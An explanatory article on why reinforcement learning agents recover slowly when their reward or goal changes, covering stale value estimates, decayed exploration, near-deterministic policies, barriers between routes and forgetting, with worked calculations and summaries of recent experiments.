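# Why reinforcement learners struggle to recover when the goal changes, and how reusable skills are meant to help

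## What a change of goal means for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a number as its reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Such agents play games, steer robots and control traffic signals. Their training usually assumes that what earns reward will stay the same. When a designer changes what earns reward, an agent that had mastered its first goal often adapts slowly to the second, and sometimes more slowly than an untrained agent would. One proposed remedy is to give the agent skills, which are lower-level behaviours that serve more than one goal, and let it recombine them whenever the goal changes.

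A small grid world shows the difficulty. Walls divide it into four rooms, and each of the four inner walls has a doorway one cell wide. The agent starts every attempt, or episode, in the north-west room and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Only entering the east doorway, which joins the two eastern rooms, earns a reward, of 1, and doing so ends the episode. After enough episodes the agent takes a short route every time, through the north doorway, across the north-east room and down. The experimenter then moves the reward to a cell in the south-west room and leaves the walls in place. The way to the new goal is through the west doorway, a few steps from the start. The agent still walks to the east doorway, where it now collects nothing, and it does the same in the next episode.

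The grid comes from a 1999 paper on reusable skills by Sutton, Precup and Singh, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Researchers still use it, but their versions differ. In *Learning to Interrupt* (2018), the goal is the east doorway, as here. In *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019), the chosen move takes effect two times in three, and otherwise one of the other three moves replaces it. The grids in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) have rooms of three by three or five by five cells, and the goal stays at the centre of the top-right room throughout training. Episode counts from one version therefore do not carry over to another.

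### How the agent learns its first goal

The agent's cell is its state, and each move is an action. The dynamics are the probabilities P of reaching each next state from a given state and action. Together with a reward function R and a discount γ, they make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, which researchers write as (S, A, P, R, γ). The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the quantity to maximise is the return:

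G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. With γ = 0.9 and moves that always succeed, the cell beside the east doorway has a value of 1, a cell two steps away has 0.9, and a cell ten steps away has about 0.39. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Under the best policy in the grid, each move takes the agent to a cell with a higher value until it reaches the doorway.

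Some methods learn the values and read the policy off them. Q-learning, the best known, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and corrects it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step. If α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0, the estimate for stepping into the doorway rises to 0.1 the first time the agent does it. The next time the agent comes the same way, the estimate for the step before rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and with more visits the doorway's influence spreads backwards through the grid. To find the doorway, the agent has to explore by trying actions that its estimates do not favour.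 It usually does this by making a random move in a small fraction ε of cases and the highest-valued move otherwise.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has weights θ, for instance the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and for each action a that the agent took in state s the simplest rule changes them by

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)

where G is the return that followed the action. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and G sets how far to go, so actions that came before a lot of reward become more frequent. Exploration comes from the policy's own randomness. Actor-critic methods join the two approaches: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values that guide the actor's updates.

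The experiments on goal changes repeatedly use two actor-critic algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy using experience that policy has just gathered, limits how much each update can change the policy, and then discards the experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience in a replay buffer, learns action values from it repeatedly, and gives the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness.

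A replay buffer can delay forgetting after the goal changes. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then switched to diagonal bays. PPO's success at perpendicular parking fell drastically after the switch. SAC's success held until about 1.25 million steps, when new data began to push the old data out of its buffer.

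### Reward, dynamics and goals as inputs

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes a change of task as an abrupt switch from one MDP, (S, A, P₀, R₀, γ), to another, (S, A, P₁, R₁, γ). Experimenters often change the transition function P and the reward function R together, but a goal change, strictly speaking, replaces R₀ with R₁ and leaves P unchanged.

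Everything the agent could know about the layout of the grid is still true after such a change. The doorways are in the same places, and a step to the right still leads to the cell on the right. However, a Q-learning agent does not store these facts separately. Each of its estimates combines the layout and the old reward into one number, which is now wrong. For example, the estimate beside the east doorway is still near 1, but if the new goal is twenty steps from there, the correct value is about 0.14. In the north-west room, the policy sends the agent out through the wrong door.

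Correction starts slowly. With α at 0.1, one unrewarded arrival at the old goal lowers the final estimate only from 1 to 0.9. The simple policy-gradient rule doesn't change the weights until the agent reaches the new goal by accident, because it multiplies the whole update by the return, which is 0 until then.

Now suppose that the reward stays at the east doorway and the experimenter bricks up the north one. This changes the dynamics but not the goal, and the agent's experience of the layout is out of date. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, followed a PPO agent through two real updates to the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which changed the rules while winning remained the goal. The first update lowered the agent's win rate with one character by ten percentage points, almost entirely because of a single card. Further training recovered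 the loss within three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had taken. The second update changed 40 cards and cut the win rate with another character from 55% to 21%. After 300 million further decisions, the agent had regained 10 of those 34 points, no faster than it had first learned the character.

Other players are also part of the dynamics. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026), an opponent's behavior changed, and PPO agents that started from the old policy outperformed agents trained from scratch within a budget of 300,000 steps. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent driving a real model car took about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in the car's dynamics, compared with 40,000 for the move from simulation to the real car. Those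 experiments kept the reward fixed, and the paper lists reward changes as future work. Good recovery in them is weak evidence about goal changes, because an agent whose goal stays the same can still collect some reward while it adapts.

A goal can also be an input to the policy. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), receives the state and the current goal g, such as the coordinates of a target cell. Formally, the task does not change when g takes a new value, because g is part of what the agent observes. An agent that has practised with many target cells may walk straight to a new one. If it fails, its training did not generalise to that value of g.

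In this arrangement the agent learns of the new goal at once. When only the reward function changes, it usually gets no notice and has to infer the change from its rewards. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) tests this kind of change by swapping a reward of 100 between opposite corners of a nine-by-nine grid every 300 episodes. Over 1,000 runs, standard Q-learning needed 256 episodes on average to converge after the first swap, and after the later swaps it did not converge before the next one. The paper's modified agent monitors its reward per episode for a sudden shift and reacts when it detects one. It needed between 136 and 175 episodes to converge after each swap.

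Detection of this kind can fail. In the same researchers' traffic-signal simulation, a fall in traffic went undetected because the new rewards lay within the range that the agent had already met. (That was a change of dynamics, in the rate at which vehicles arrived, although the paper presents it alongside the changing goals.)

Some four-room experiments hide the goal from the agent and also move it constantly. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018), for example, draws a new start and a new goal for every episode. No fixed route keeps working, so the most the agent can learn is an efficient way to search the rooms. These results are evidence about exploration, and only indirectly about how an agent recovers when a goal it has learned changes.

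### Measuring recovery

Researchers measure how far performance drops when the goal changes, how long it takes to return to a good level, and what level it finally reaches. Each measure needs a comparison with learning from scratch, in which a newly initialised agent trains only on the new goal. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training from the network's existing weights. The table gives invented figures for three agents in the four-room grid, as the percentage of episodes in which each reaches the new goal within a time limit. Both pretrained agents had reached the old goal, the east doorway, in 90% of episodes.

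| Episodes on the new goal | Learning from scratch | Pretrained; new goal in the south-east room | Pretrained; new goal in the south-west room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 200 | 45 | 80 | 5 |
| 400 | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| 800 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When the goal moves to the south-east room, just beyond the old doorway, the old route is a useful start. The agent falls from 90% to 30% but stays ahead of the fresh agent for the first 400 episodes, which is positive transfer. The agent whose goal moves to the south-west room shows negative transfer. It takes 800 episodes to reach 80%, twice as long as the fresh agent. It also starts below the fresh agent because it keeps walking east, while the fresh agent sometimes finds the goal by wandering at random. Outdated values could produce this curve, and so could plasticity loss, a network's declining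 ability to learn anything new.

Surveys call the advantage at the outset *jumpstart*. *Time to threshold* compares how long the agents take to reach a chosen level, and *asymptotic performance* compares the levels at which they settle. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines all three relative to a learner without transfer, but *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines jumpstart as the agent's initial performance, so the helped agent's jumpstart in the table could be 30 or 25. The measures remain in use. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), for example, treats zero-shot success, meaning success before any practice on the new task, as jumpstart with no budget for adaptation.

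When performance is measured matters as much as which measure is used. In the table, the harmed agent is 50 points behind the fresh one at 400 episodes but level with it at 1,600, so an experimenter who reported only final performance would find no negative transfer.

Measures of transfer also differ in whether they count the earlier training: weak transfer ignores it, and strong transfer includes it. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a two-level agent that had already learned one goal converged on a second in about 6,816 episodes, while an untrained copy took about 8,620. This 21% saving shows positive transfer between goals. Under strong transfer, however, the 1,804 episodes saved would be cancelled out if the first goal had taken even a quarter as many episodes as the second took from scratch. Weak transfer is the natural measure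 when the agent already exists and its goal has just changed, but it overstates the benefit of methods that train skills in advance to prepare for new goals, because it leaves out that training.

Reinforcement learners often fail to transfer what they learned on one task to the next. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) ran 780 two-task experiments with a simulated robot arm and found that fine-tuned PPO and SAC agents learned many second tasks worse than fresh agents did, although those tasks differ in their objects as well as their rewards. But SAC agents showed hardly any loss on some of the same task groups. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) raised SAC's transfer score on a sequence of control tasks from 0.18 to 0.54, where any score above zero means that earlier tasks helped.

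## How old values and lost exploration hold an agent to its former goal

Most of those transfer experiments used neural networks, which add their own difficulties, but an agent can stay stuck on an old goal without one. When the reward changes, even an agent that only keeps a table of value estimates is slow to adapt, because its estimates for the old behaviour are too high and it has almost stopped trying anything else. Three small calculations show how much these two problems slow it down.

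### A junction with two actions

Suppose an agent comes to a junction, turns left or right, and the episode ends. Turning left used to give a reward of 1 and turning right 0, and the agent's estimates match those rewards. The experimenter then swaps the two rewards. The agent uses Q-learning with a step size α of 0.1 and acts at random on 10% of its visits. Half of those random turns go left anyway, so it turns right on 5% of visits.

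Every left turn now multiplies the left estimate by 0.9, and the first right turn raises the right estimate from 0 to 0.1. After that one success, the agent prefers right only once the left estimate falls below 0.1, which takes 22 left turns (0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098). A second right turn raises the right estimate to 0.19, so 16 left turns are enough. But the agent rarely turns right, and in about a third of runs it doesn't do so in its first 22 visits. Until it does, it keeps preferring left, because even a left estimate of 0.001 is higher than a right estimate of 0.

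Averaged over all these cases, the agent begins to prefer right after about 28 visits. An untrained agent, with both estimates at 0 and ties settled by chance, needs 2. The trained agent can learn faster or explore more, but it has to do both to come close:

| Average visits before the agent prefers the new action | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random actions | 28 | 20 |
| All actions random | 14 | 3.5 |

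With the larger step size alone, the agent spends nearly all of its 20 visits waiting for a first random right turn. With random turns alone, the old estimate still has to fall gradually. Designers commonly reduce the share of random moves during training, because these moves lower the reward once the agent knows what to do. When 1% of moves are random, the first right turn takes 200 visits on average, whatever the step size.

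This is probably why the ordinary Q-learning agent that de la Rosa and colleagues tested recovered from the first swap of its goal but not from any later one. Its share of random actions followed a single decaying schedule, so it was lower at each swap than at the one before. When their modified agent detects a shift, it resets this share to 100% and lets it decay again. It also raises the step size whenever a reward differs greatly from the prediction. Over 1,500 episodes, the modified agent took about 23,300 steps, compared with 40,700 for the ordinary agent. The experiment didn't test the two changes separately. Both agents also kept their old tables of values throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with an empty table would have done better still.

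Other recent work on changing rewards also ties exploration to a drop in performance. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) uses a grid of four rooms in which the rewarded room changes every 200 steps. One Q-learning agent reduced its share of random actions from 30% towards 1% on a fixed schedule. The other explored more whenever its reward stopped matching its behaviour, and it returned to 80% of its peak reward rate sooner after each change. The reward in this grid rises as the agent nears the centre of the active room, so any move gives some information. A goal that gives reward only on arrival is harder. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarts learning from scratch, but only when the total reward per episode falls. This earned more reward than restarting on a fixed schedule, because the agent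 kept using what it had learned for as long as it still worked.

Not every rule for increasing exploration helps. In the robot-control experiments in the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), simple random exploration did well, and methods that explored in response to short-term change did worse than methods based on the whole of training or methods that ignored time. These experiments changed the environment rather than the goal, so they are only indirect evidence about goal changes.

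### Ten steps down a corridor

At a junction, one random move is enough to find the new reward, but usually it takes many in a row. For example, an agent might start in a corridor, ten steps from each end, with the old reward at the left end and the new one at the right. An untrained agent that moves at random takes 100 steps on average to reach an end, and half the time it reaches the right end first.

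The trained agent steps left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05. The standard formula for a random walk with two exits gives its chance of reaching the right end first:

1 / (1 + (0.95 / 0.05)¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³

That is about 1.6 in 10 trillion. Instead the agent arrives at the left end after about 11 steps, collects nothing, and starts again.

The figure holds only until the agent has unlearned its old values. The estimate for the last step before the left end drops first, falling each time the agent arrives and finds no reward. The drop then spreads backwards, just as the value once did. After 22 walks straight to the left end, the estimate for the last step is down to 10% of its old size, the one before it to 34%, and the fifth from the end to 94%. The estimate for the first step out of the middle has barely changed, and it takes nearly 100 walks to fall by half.

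An agent that has also learned the value of turning back gets stuck in a different way. With a discount of 0.9, stepping back from the last cell is worth 0.81, while three empty arrivals lower the value of going forward to 0.73 (0.9³), so the agent would rather retreat. One cell back, the estimates still point left, so it turns round again. As it paces near the old end, it lowers the estimates there, and the stretch it has unlearned grows. The right end comes within practical reach only once that stretch includes the middle of the corridor. Returning the share of random moves to 100% would immediately give the agent the same odds as an untrained one, whatever its table holds, but for a while it would also stop using everything useful in the table.

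Optimism is a more directed remedy. If the designer sets the estimate for every untried action higher than any real reward, the estimate falls once the agent tries that action, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried and searches the corridor systematically. By the time the goal changes, however, the agent has usually tried everything, and no high estimates remain to make it explore again.

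Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, have a way of renewing it. At every learning step they pick states at random, whether or not the agent has been there lately, and pull the estimates for those states a little way towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b

Old estimates fade when b is near 0, while a high b gradually makes neglected actions attractive again. Suppose the junction agent makes no random turns and, from the moment of the change, both its estimates are pulled towards 1 by 1.5% per visit. It comes to prefer right after 18 visits. Before the change, however, a baseline above 1 would make the agent keep going back to check the right turn while the left one still gave the reward, and it would lose reward each time.

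Störck and colleagues also work out when forgetting helps. They bound the error in an estimate that the agent hasn't updated for some time. The bound favours forgetting the estimate completely if it may have drifted further from the truth than the baseline is, and keeping it unchanged otherwise. An agent seldom knows which is the case, so in practice they make it forget a little everywhere.

In two of the test environments, only the reward changed. In ChooseBox, the agent must pick up one of two boxes, and the correct box switches three times in two million steps without any visible sign. A quick correct choice earns nearly 10. The baseline learner was DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that reduces its share of random actions on a fixed schedule. It averaged 0.7 per episode over all of training, and 1.6 with the decay added. PPO hardly learned the task (0.1). In a lunar landing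 game where the target pad moved without notice, DQN averaged −281, much worse than a copy that stopped learning after 200,000 steps (−111). Adding the decay raised DQN's average to 14, but PPO, which keeps no old experience, reached 24. The decay therefore improved DQN a good deal but did not clearly beat the alternatives, and its lead in the overall ranking was not statistically significant.

The method is limited to settings with a supply of valid states to sample. ChooseBox has 2,016 states, so the experimenters could generate any of them on demand, but nobody can do that for camera images without a model of what the camera might see. The method also adds three settings to choose: the baseline, the rate of forgetting and the number of states to sample. In the experiments that used strong optimism to find hidden rewards, the goal never changed, and the experimenters reduced the optimism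 during training. An agent trained on that schedule would have little optimism left if the goal changed later.

### Policies that have become nearly certain

Policy-gradient agents have the same difficulty in another form. A softmax policy gives each action a numerical preference θ and chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Let p be the probability of the new action at the junction, which pays 1 while the old one pays 0. The average reward is then p, and its gradient with respect to the new action's preference is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 that is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller. The small number is an average: the agent takes the new action once in a thousand visits and learns nothing on the others.

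With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 5,000 updates, while starting from 0.01 takes about 540. The time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability, so the more thoroughly an agent has mastered its old goal, the longer it takes to switch to a new one. Similar lock-in occurs within reusable sub-policies. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) found that in three fifths of states, a typical sub-policy learned by the option-critic algorithm had settled on the first action that looked good.

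A third action makes the trap harder to escape. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that almost always chooses the middle one. The worst action lowers the average reward below 0.9, so the middle action looks better than average and the policy's preference for it rises. Each action's update is scaled by its probability, which barely slows the middle action's rise but greatly slows the best action's. Near that point, the best action gains on the middle one only if it is at least four times as probable as the worst. From one bad start, ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. In the simulations of *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), it spent about 8 million iterations near a suboptimal action.

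A goal change creates this situation when the old behaviour still earns nearly as much as the new one, and the smaller the difference in reward, the longer the agent takes to escape.

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds τ × H to the reward, where H measures how random the policy is and τ sets the weight. Most of its benefit comes from its effect before the change. Under the old goal, the best policy with the bonus still gives the other action a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is 0.7% when τ is 0.2. When the goal changes, the pull towards the new action, counting the bonus, is therefore about 13 times as strong as it would be with no bonus and a probability of 0.001. The drawback is that the agent keeps choosing the wrong action 0.7% of the time for as long as the bonus lasts, or 12% of the time if τ is 0.5.

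Entropy bonuses may also make optimisation easier. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that more random policies smoothed the optimisation landscape in some environments and connected separate local optima. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) halves the bonus weight τ in stages, so that the policy escapes flat regions early and still converges to the best one. This schedule suits a fixed goal, but if the goal changes after the last stage, hardly any bonus remains to encourage exploration.

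Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, ask how strong the bonus should be when the task keeps changing. In a simplified version of the problem, they show that the loss in each round is at most a fixed amount plus

C₁ ξ / λ + C₂ λ

where λ is the weight of the bonus, ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A small λ makes the first term large, because the agent is slow to follow. A large λ makes the second large, because the agent acts too randomly when nothing is changing. The best λ grows with the square root of ξ, so a change four times as big calls for twice the bonus. An agent can't observe ξ, so the method watches the larger errors in its value predictions, which tend to rise when old values go stale, and raises or lowers the bonus accordingly.

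The experiments covered four algorithms and twelve tasks. The clearest goal changes came in a simple two-dimensional task with several goals. After abrupt changes there, SAC needed 7.8% of its training steps to return to its earlier level, and 3.7% with the adjustable bonus. For PPO, the bonus reduced the share from 7.6% to 3.7%. SAC already tunes its own bonus, but towards a fixed amount of randomness that doesn't respond to a change of goal. Averages over all twelve tasks also improved, although most of those tasks changed physics or dynamics. All the agents compared were pretrained, so the experiments show faster recovery but don't test for negative transfer.

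Mei and Osband change the gradient rather than the reward. They weight each term by a function of how much better than average the action is and how improbable it was, so improbable actions that do worse than average barely count. In its strictest form, the rule ignores every action that does worse than average, so the worst action no longer helps keep the favoured action's probability high. To test the rule, they spent between 1 and 10,000 steps training a neural network to give one wrong digit for every handwritten numeral, then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, longer wrong training led to more errors at the end, while with the modified rule the number of errors stayed about the same.

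Ignoring bad outcomes can lead a learner to a worse policy. In one example, a single adjustable number sets the probability of an action in two equally common situations. The action gains 10 in one and loses 100 in the other, so the best choice is never to take it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this, but the strict rule, which ignores bad outcomes, settles on taking the action one time in eleven.

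### Barriers between the old behaviour and the new

In all these examples, the first steps towards the new behaviour earn no reward. In other cases, they are heavily penalised. If a car has learned to pass an obstacle on the right and must now pass it on the left, adjusting its steering little by little would at some point make it drive into the obstacle.

Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) argue in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* that fine-tuning is difficult when the old and new goals require routes in different homotopy classes. Two routes belong to the same class if one can bend gradually into the other without touching a barrier, which can be any set of states with a large penalty. Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights in small steps, and each step changes the route only slightly, so an agent moving from one class to another must produce routes that hit the barrier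 along the way. The penalty there creates a steep gradient that pushes the weights back to where they came from. An untrained agent doesn't have to cross the barrier because it hasn't yet settled on a route on either side.

The old and new tasks have the same dynamics and barriers and differ only in reward. The argument requires that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the actions, and that small changes in the actions cause only small changes in what happens next. It also requires a small learning rate and bounded gradients. A softmax agent at a junction fails the first condition because it can shift probability from left to right without producing a route in between, so the argument applies to continuous actions such as steering angles. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh point out that modern optimisers with large steps can sometimes jump the barrier, though this risks making training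 unstable.

Their remedy relaxes the problem and then restores it. The agent first trains on the new goal without the barrier's penalty, starting from the old policy, and its route drifts across. The penalty then returns in stages, as a gradually larger fine or as a fine on a gradually larger part of the barrier. The obstacle itself stays in place throughout. In the simplest experiment a simulated car had to switch from passing a barrier on the right to passing it on the left. The table gives the average number of training steps to reach the target score, in thousands, over five runs:

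| Barrier size | Fine-tuning | Learning from scratch | Relaxing, then restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 55 | 117 |
| 3 | over 256 | 88 | 163 |
| 5 | 157 | 145 | 103 |
| 7 | 241 | 77 | 112 |

At size 7, fine-tuning took 241 thousand steps and learning from scratch took 77 thousand, a clear case of negative transfer from a change of reward alone. The results varied irregularly with barrier size. Fine-tuning was more than twice as slow as learning from scratch at the smallest size. At size 3, most of the fine-tuning runs missed the target within the budget of 256 thousand steps, but at size 5 fine-tuning came close to learning from scratch. With five runs per cell and large differences between runs, the table is good evidence that fine-tuning can be much slower than learning from scratch, but weak evidence that barrier size determines by how much. The relaxed route was slower than learning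 from scratch at three of the four sizes.

In a lunar landing game with a barrier in the middle, fine-tuning failed within 300 thousand steps in both directions, while learning from scratch took 232 and 163 thousand. With a relaxed barrier penalty, fine-tuning succeeded in 75 and 38 thousand steps. Raising PPO's entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 also made fine-tuning succeed there, in 113 and 97 thousand steps, but the same change failed on the car with a barrier of size 7. More randomness makes the agent more likely to reach the other side by chance, but also more likely to hit the barrier on the way.

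A harder version of the car task has two barriers in a row, giving four routes and twelve possible switches between them. Learning from scratch was faster in five of the switches, and fine-tuning was faster in four. In the other three, which all led to the same route, neither method succeeded within 300 thousand steps. Fine-tuning was faster in the switch from passing both barriers on the right to passing both on the left, taking about 40 thousand steps against 68 thousand from scratch. This switch changes sides twice, so the result doesn't fit the simple reading of the argument, in which every barrier crossed makes fine-tuning harder. The learned routes were lopsided, so some switches may have been shorter than their descriptions suggest, and the step size may have been large enough to jump over a barrier.

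Results on the other tasks were just as mixed. A simulated four-legged walker had to change which way it held one leg, across a band of forbidden joint angles, and fine-tuning was slightly quicker than learning from scratch (2.06 million steps against 2.29 million). When a feeding robot had to learn to tip its spoon down instead of up, fine-tuning did not succeed within 2 million steps, while learning from scratch took 494 thousand. Both methods failed when a robot arm had to reach round the other side of a wall, and only the relaxed route worked.

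Relaxing the penalty only works if the designer knows in advance which states make up the barrier and can switch their penalty off. This usually requires a simulator, since a real car would still hit the wall. The method also assumes that the agent masters each stage before the next one starts. It is guaranteed to reach the best policy only in the version that grows a single barrier, and for several barriers Cao, Kwon and Sadigh found that raising the penalty did better on average. The step totals for the single-barrier car task and the robot-arm task appear to leave out the steps that earlier stages used, because those runs began from policies taken from the second-to-last stage.

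## How training on a new goal can undo behaviour that was still correct

When the goal changes, some of what an agent has learned is usually still correct. In the four-room grid, the old route stays useful when the reward moves just beyond the east doorway. Old value estimates and reduced exploration explain why the agent is slow to find the last few steps. But in many experiments the agent also gets worse at the part it already knew and has to learn it again. This happens because training penalizes correct decisions when a failure follows them, and because it changes the agent's behaviour in states the agent no longer visits.

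### Blame that reaches correct decisions

Suppose a task takes three decisions, A, then B, then C, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for succeeding at the end. After the agent has mastered the task, the last step changes so that D succeeds and C fails. The agent still chooses A, B and C, and gets a reward of 0.

An actor-critic agent that judges each action by all the reward that followed it compares this reward of 0 with the critic's prediction of 1. The difference of −1 applies to all three actions, so A and B become less probable although they were correct. One-step Q-learning instead compares each estimate with the estimate for the next state. The estimates for A and B stay at 1 because the estimate for the state that follows each of them is still 1. Only the estimate for C falls, from 1 to 0.9 if α is 0.1. Further failures lower the earlier estimates a little. After the second, the estimates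 for A, B and C are 1, 0.99 and 0.81. But the alternatives to A and B never earned anything, so the agent keeps choosing A and B while it looks for D.

In a softmax policy, each action's probability also depends on the preferences for all the actions available in that state, and so does each update. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. It takes the most likely one, and the result is worse than predicted by 1. With a step size α of 0.1, the policy-gradient rule lowers that action's preference by 0.01 and raises the other two by 0.005 each, although the agent tried neither of them.

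Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, state a general condition for avoiding such ties. A learning rule is modular if the correction to one decision gives no information about the correction to any other, for someone who already knows the episode and the agent's networks before the update. In symbols,

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

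where δ_t is the correction at step t, x is the record of the episode and f stands for the functions that score the actions. I measures how far knowing some of the corrections would shorten a description of the rest. No program can compute this in general, so Chang and colleagues prove that an easier test is equivalent. It consists of writing out how the rule calculates its corrections and looking for a hidden intermediate quantity that feeds more than one of them. If there is none, the rule is modular. The test doesn't require any training.

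Every policy-gradient method fails the modularity test because each correction depends on the sum that normalises the action probabilities. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because the corrections at those steps share the same reward total. One-step value learning passes. For the whole agent to be modular, the functions that score different actions must also have separate weights. A Q-learning table meets this requirement, as would a separate network for each action. DQN doesn't, because it computes all its action values with one network.

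The proof covers only episodes without cycles. If an agent returns to a state, two different steps lead into that state, and its value is used in the corrections to both. Chang and colleagues treat such episodes as exceptions, but an agent wandering through the four-room grid often re-enters cells. The equation is also asymptotic: it holds up to a constant that becomes negligible only for very long descriptions, so it gives no exact result for a particular network. Finally, it concerns a single update. Over many updates, even a modular agent's decisions come to depend on one another, as the fall of B's estimate to 0.99 shows.

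### Changing one decision out of three

Chang and colleagues compared PPO, a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, and a modular learner called the cloned Vickrey society. In the cloned Vickrey society, each action has its own network, which bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the highest bid in the next state. A network does best by bidding what its action is worth, so the auction amounts to one-step value learning.

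The experimenters trained each learner on tasks of two or three decisions, changed one decision and continued training, with ten random seeds per task. The auction learned the original tasks about as fast as the two PPO agents but adapted faster than both to all nine changes. Its lead was larger when the changed decision came later. When only the last of three decisions changed, it adapted 13.9 times faster than PPO. For PPO with separate networks, the probabilities of the first two actions fell after the change and then rose again, although those actions were still correct. PPO adapted faster with separate networks than with shared ones, but still more slowly than the auction, so shared credit seems to do harm even without shared weights.

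These tasks are tiny, and the experimenters changed what an action does, not what earns reward. Blame would spread the same way if the reward moved, as in the example with A, B and C, but this experiment doesn't test that.

A second experiment measured forgetting. One task required A and then C, another required B and then D, and one bit of the state told them apart. The agents learned the first task, then the second, then the first again. PPO and the auction had originally learned the first task at similar speeds, but on the return the auction was more than ten times faster. PPO with separate networks was as slow as ordinary PPO to learn the second task, yet it returned to the first as quickly as the auction did. Separate networks alone were enough here, which suggests that PPO lost the first task mainly because its actions shared weights. (Options, which put decisions into different sub-policies,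 are another way of keeping them apart.)

### Skills that the agent has stopped practising

In those small tasks, every episode passed through every decision. In a longer task, an agent may spend millions of steps on the early part before it reaches the rest, and each update to its shared weights can change how it would act in the later part. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, call one form of this problem the state coverage gap. The agent already behaves well in states far from the start, but it hasn't learned how to act in the nearby states it must cross first. While it learns this, its skill in the distant states decays, and it gathers no experience there that would correct the decay.

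An agent with only two weights, w and b, shows how this happens. It has to walk right along a corridor to an apple, then left to carry the apple home. It observes only a number o, which is −c before it has the apple and c afterwards. It moves right with probability σ(wo + b), where σ converts the score wo + b into a probability. Its earlier training covered only the way home, so it has learned to go left. Now it must learn to go right before it has the apple. A gradient step that raises the score on the way out by 1 + c² also raises the score on the way home by 1 − c². When c is 1, the way home is unaffected. When c is smaller, the step makes the agent less likely to go left on the way home. The unwanted increase is 60% as large as the intended one when c is 0.5, and 98% as large when c is 0.1. Consistent with this, the agent forgot more in simulations when the two phases looked more alike.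 It also forgot more in longer corridors, because it took longer to reach the apple and start practising the way home.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested the state coverage gap on a simulated robot arm that had to complete four Meta-World tasks in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. A SAC agent that had already mastered the last two then trained on all four. While it learned to hammer and push, its success at the two tasks it knew fell to zero. For the wall task this happened within 100,000 steps, when the network still gave high probabilities to some of the right actions. By 500,000 steps it gave low probabilities to all of them. The agent eventually relearned the task but ended with a different policy, and overall it learned no faster than an agent starting from scratch.

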